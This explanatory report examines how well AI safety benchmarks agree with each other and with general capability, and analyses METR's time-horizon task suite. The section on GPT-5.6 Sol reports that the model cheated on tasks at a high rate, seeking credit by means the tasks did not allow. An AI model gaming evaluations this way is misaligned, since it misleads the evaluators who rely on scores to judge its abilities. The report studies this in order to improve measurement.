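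The exception is a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks. Its correlation with a set of questions from the US law school admission test was 0.50. This is evidence that format affects how models rank, but it comes from only one benchmark. Even there, assuming separate abilities predicted individual answers noticeably better than assuming a single ability, with a gain of 0.030.

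The evidence from bias benchmarks is stronger. Several of them score gender and race bias separately. If gender bias were one consistent property, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more closely than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite, with correlations within a benchmark higher by an average of 0.72. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks was at most 0.28.

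A model trained to avoid gender stereotypes may also avoid racial ones, which would explain why scores from the same benchmark agree, but not why two benchmarks of gender bias disagree. "Format" here, though, covers every difference between the two benchmarks, including their tasks and definitions of bias.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

An earlier study asked how far safety benchmarks simply reward more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of results that varies most between models, known as the first principal component, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in those results. The researchers then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher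 meant safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with TAP attacks | Resisting prompts refined by another model | −0.43 |
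| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores tracked general capability at least as closely as many capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on such benchmarks just by training a larger model, then present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

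A benchmark closely linked to capability can still be valid, because more capable models may really be better at recognising moral problems. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves with capability, safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous, as the WMDP result shows.

It may seem odd that safety benchmarks can follow capability yet disagree with one another. But they don't all follow it in the same direction or to the same degree. Suppose benchmarks A and B have nothing in common except their link to capability, C. Their correlation should then be approximately

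ρ(A, B) ≈ ρ(A, C) × ρ(B, C)

Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and the sycophancy test as "machine ethics". With their figures, the formula gives a correlation of 0.82 × (−0.67) ≈ −0.55, so the two would tend to rank models in opposite orders. CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval both test bias, but the formula gives them a correlation of only about 0.1. They would agree closely only if both detected the same tendency towards bias in models.

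Desai and colleagues' newer and larger sample supports much of the earlier finding. A single ability predicted answers to ethics and capability benchmarks as well as it predicted answers to two capability benchmarks. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability. But averaged over ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, and ignoring sign, the correlation with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 stronger than with other safety concepts.

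The two studies seem to disagree about bias. Ren and colleagues say bias benchmarks generally have a low correlation with capability, while Desai and colleagues list bias among the concepts more closely tied to capability than to other kinds of safety. Part of the difference comes from how they measure these links. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.4 as low, whereas Desai and colleagues compare the average strength of correlations and count negative ones as links too.

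The scoring rule can also determine whether benchmark scores correlate with capability. Wang and colleagues used R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. With the same models, records and answers, accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the academic test MMLU, while accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16.

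### BBQ, a bias benchmark that resembles a reasoning test

BBQ is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In a typical ambiguous question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model that stereotypes might pick John, but so might one that is just bad at reasoning. For comparison, BBQ also has "disambiguated" questions, whose text includes enough information to answer them.

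Desai and colleagues averaged models' accuracy on BBQ's two kinds of question and compared the ranking with those from other benchmarks. Ignoring direction, the BBQ ranking's average correlation was 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy is a poor substitute for other bias tests, but weaker evidence that BBQ mainly tests reasoning, because bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that even a modest correlation with reasoning could be stronger. By contrast, OR-Bench's over-refusal score agreed far more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with benchmarks of any capability the researchers tried.

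Ren and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and BBQ was 0.77 for the disambiguated questions and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. This suggests that the disambiguated half is why BBQ resembles a reasoning test. That half may matter less for newer models, since Desai and colleagues found that the stronger models were almost tied on its questions about gender and race.

Either way, averaging the halves can make a more capable model look less biased. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, also found that BBQ accuracy rose with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family. Developers still report this score as evidence about bias. Desai and colleagues examined 11 recent model releases and found that it was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. BBQ also provides a separate bias score, which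 developers report less often.

### Five explanations for weak agreement

Safety benchmarks might disagree because their scores are noisy, strong models are nearly tied, their formats differ, they define safety differently, or their builders selected different items. Desai and colleagues say their method measures agreement without explaining its causes, but their results make some of these explanations less likely.

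Noise can't fully explain why the rankings differ. Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair helped predict the hidden answers, and it helped more for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. It wouldn't have helped if both benchmarks measured the same ability and only random errors separated their rankings, so the models must have behaved in consistently different ways on the two.

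Noise could still make agreement look weaker than it is. The researchers compared their rankings with HELM's for 14 benchmarks, but only one of those tests safety. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, ranks models on part of a benchmark and uses that ranking's agreement with the full benchmark's as the standard for judging agreement with other tests. If rankings on half of a bias benchmark had a correlation of only 0.6 with rankings on the whole, a correlation of 0.5 with another bias benchmark would be fairly good.

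When few models are tested, two benchmarks can appear correlated by chance. After testing seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

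Nearly tied scores are also unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because Desai and colleagues had removed the benchmarks with the smallest gaps between models. The models they compared ranged from very small ones to leading commercial systems, which makes differences easier to see. A buyer who compares only the best models will find more near-ties. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a review of 60 benchmarks in which 29 could barely separate the top models.

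The study can't fully separate the effects of a benchmark's format, its definition of the concept and its selection of items. Any of the three can cause consistent differences in how models behave on two benchmarks. Two bias benchmarks may give different results because only one uses multiple choice, because one measures stereotypes and the other unequal decisions, or because they cover different situations. Desai and colleagues also point out that a valid concept can have parts that aren't correlated. For example, doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that needn't rise and fall together.

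Results for agents suggest that rankings depend heavily on how a benchmark defines safety. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran four benchmarks on 12 models and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. This is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about −0.2. But the four benchmarks covered three different risks: harmful requests, hidden instructions, and agents that break rules to reach a goal.

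Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement when two tests targeted the same behaviour. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The comparison covered only 19 models, so the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97) and the true agreement could be weak or almost perfect.

To isolate the effect of item selection, researchers would need different teams to write prompts to the same definition, in the same format and for the same judges. AILuminate already meets most of these requirements, since three suppliers each wrote about a third of its prompts to a common standard. MLCommons could rank the models separately on each supplier's prompts and check whether those rankings differ more than rankings based on random thirds of the prompts. If they do, that would be evidence of a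 selection effect, but the test couldn't detect the effect of a hazard that the common standard leaves out.

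## METR's task suite, where few long tasks have measured human times

The evaluation non-profit METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Safety researchers follow this figure because a model that can finish long technical projects alone could also carry out dangerous ones. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the seven models it compared on both versions kept their order, but some of their horizons moved by more than half. The human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates rather than measurements.

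According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no money.

### From test runs to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which file is a script. Another 97 are mostly software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour research tasks from a collection called RE-Bench. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

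P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the curve from 0 to 1 used earlier for exam questions. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 should solve 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Doubling every human time would double every model's horizon and leave the ranking unchanged. Errors confined to the long tasks' times would mostly change the horizons of the strongest models, because weak models fail those tasks whatever their recorded length.

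### Tasks that a program can mark

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that tasks in the suite must be self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by a program. METR doesn't list failure by current models among its criteria, and Kwa and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for selecting questions that models failed.

Choosing tasks that a program can mark probably makes models look more capable than they are at ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real jobs. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. METR tested the effect of such differences by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the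 messier ones. In later work, METR found that models succeeded substantially less often when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

The effect on the trend is less clear. Performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, but a program could score every task in that comparison. Developers can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Models may therefore be improving faster on this kind of work than on work that only people can judge.

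Automatic scoring can also make models look worse when a test rejects good work, as tests in some of the faulty coding tasks did. METR removed or revised tasks with scoring errors in January 2026.

### Whose working times count

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and the time they spent on the other 272 didn't count.

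Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, while two others give up after 10 hours. METR would record 4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times (√(2 × 8)), although half of the people hadn't finished after 10. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter and so lowers the models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

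The choice of people has the opposite effect, making the human times longer. METR's testers don't know the projects, so they need more time than someone who does the same work every day. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the code. METR accepts that its human times probably overstate how long experts take on familiar work.

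ErnestScribbler also raises a possible bias that no one can test for with the public data. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. METR would then underestimate horizons most for the best models, and the trend it estimates would be too slow.

### Estimated times for the longest tasks

When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, either because nobody tried it or because everyone who tried it failed, a researcher usually estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. The tasks without measured times may therefore be unusually hard. In January, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite.

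In a technical note from March, METR (2026) compared earlier estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured value. Even if estimates are too high as often as too low, the tasks recorded as longest will tend to be those with overestimated times.

Suppose a suite has 90 tasks that really take 4 hours and 10 that really take 16. The estimates are four times too high for 10% of each group, four times too low for another 10%, and correct for the rest. Seventeen tasks have a recorded time of 16 hours, but nine of them take only 4. A model that can do all the 4-hour tasks but none of the 16-hour ones would solve 9 of the 17, or 53%, and would seem to have a horizon of about 16 hours. The same kind of error made the replacement images for ImageNet harder than their votes suggested.

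METR tried two ways of measuring how much this matters. When it capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. It also added extra noise to the human times and used the resulting changes in the horizons to extrapolate back to a suite without noise. That reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%, depending on the fit, but METR warns that the true effect is very uncertain.

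### What the January suite changed

METR built the new suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite, and its announcement compares old and new figures for seven of them:

| Model | Old suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
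| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |

The seven models kept the same order, which is unsurprising because most were far apart. But Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 to 1.5 times GPT-5's. METR had also moved to different testing software, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimate on the old tasks to 4 h 30 min. The new tasks therefore seem to have added about 50 minutes, although some of each change is random.

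Older models' estimated horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the estimated trend became steeper. Among models released since 2023, horizons doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of adding tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria".

Replacing tasks can matter this much because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for a model. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Kwa and colleagues point out that choosing easier tasks tends to raise every model's horizon together, so they trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

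METR keeps most of its tasks private but has published about 15% of them, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the new suite. When METR scored models on the private tasks alone, most time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86–100% of runs, compared with 0–50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

A handful of tasks accounted for much of Claude Opus 4.6's lead. Data leakage could produce such a result, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench.

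### A curve with little to hold it down

No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so strong models fail few tasks and there is little data for the long end of their curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

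With so few hard tasks, the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model solves 75% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 12 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 1, but 9 hours if β is 1.35. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although their answers had not changed.

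Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. A developer who fixed a model's mistakes on easy tasks could therefore lower its reported horizon.

Multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.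 Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the early trend may overstate how much they improved.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a high rate of cheating, meaning runs in which the model sought credit by means the task didn't allow. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

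| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the runs may seem neutral, but it is itself a selection. Let c be the share of runs with cheating and s the success rate in the other runs. Let q be the success rate the cheating runs would have had if the model had followed the rules. The model's success rate without cheating would then be

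(1 − c)s + cq

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes q is 0, and counting them as successes assumes it is 1. Discarding them assumes q equals s, meaning the discarded runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. But if a model cheats mostly on attempts it would otherwise have failed, discarding those runs removes more failures than successes. If c is 40%, s is 50% and q is 20%, the success rate without cheating would be 38%. Discarding the runs gives 50%, while counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gives 30%.

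Discarding runs can also remove whole tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. Reweighting cannot replace a missing task, so the curve extends past the remaining tasks with little data to constrain it. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The choice has little effect on models that rarely cheat and more on those that cheat often, so it can change how models compare. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while under either alternative it is far ahead. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That judgment fits the lowest figure better than the other two.

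### Horizons on other work

On SWE-bench Verified, the horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Developers estimated the SWE-bench times, and Kwa and colleagues found these estimates too short for the easiest tasks. This would make the weaker models' horizons look too low and the growth look too fast.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

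OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives newer figures from research inside the company. Agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If β = 1 and tasks fall in the middle of each range, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.4 to 3 hours in October.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, partly because mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks. The horizon calculated from OpenAI's data is only about a quarter of the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if OpenAI's times refer to researchers who know the code, the difference between maintainers and contractors could explain a gap that large, even if scoring had no effect.

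Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. A fixed difference in working speed couldn't explain that. But the 50% horizons calculated above doubled every four or five months, close to the four months METR had suggested for 2024, so they don't show the same slowdown. Both comparisons cover only a few months, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed in that time.

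METR has since moved beyond tasks that a program can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives new results on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This is evidence of a weakness that the older tasks could miss, although a test that every model fails can't rank the models. The result also depends on what METR's staff find useful, so their opinion replaces the automatic test as the reference answer.
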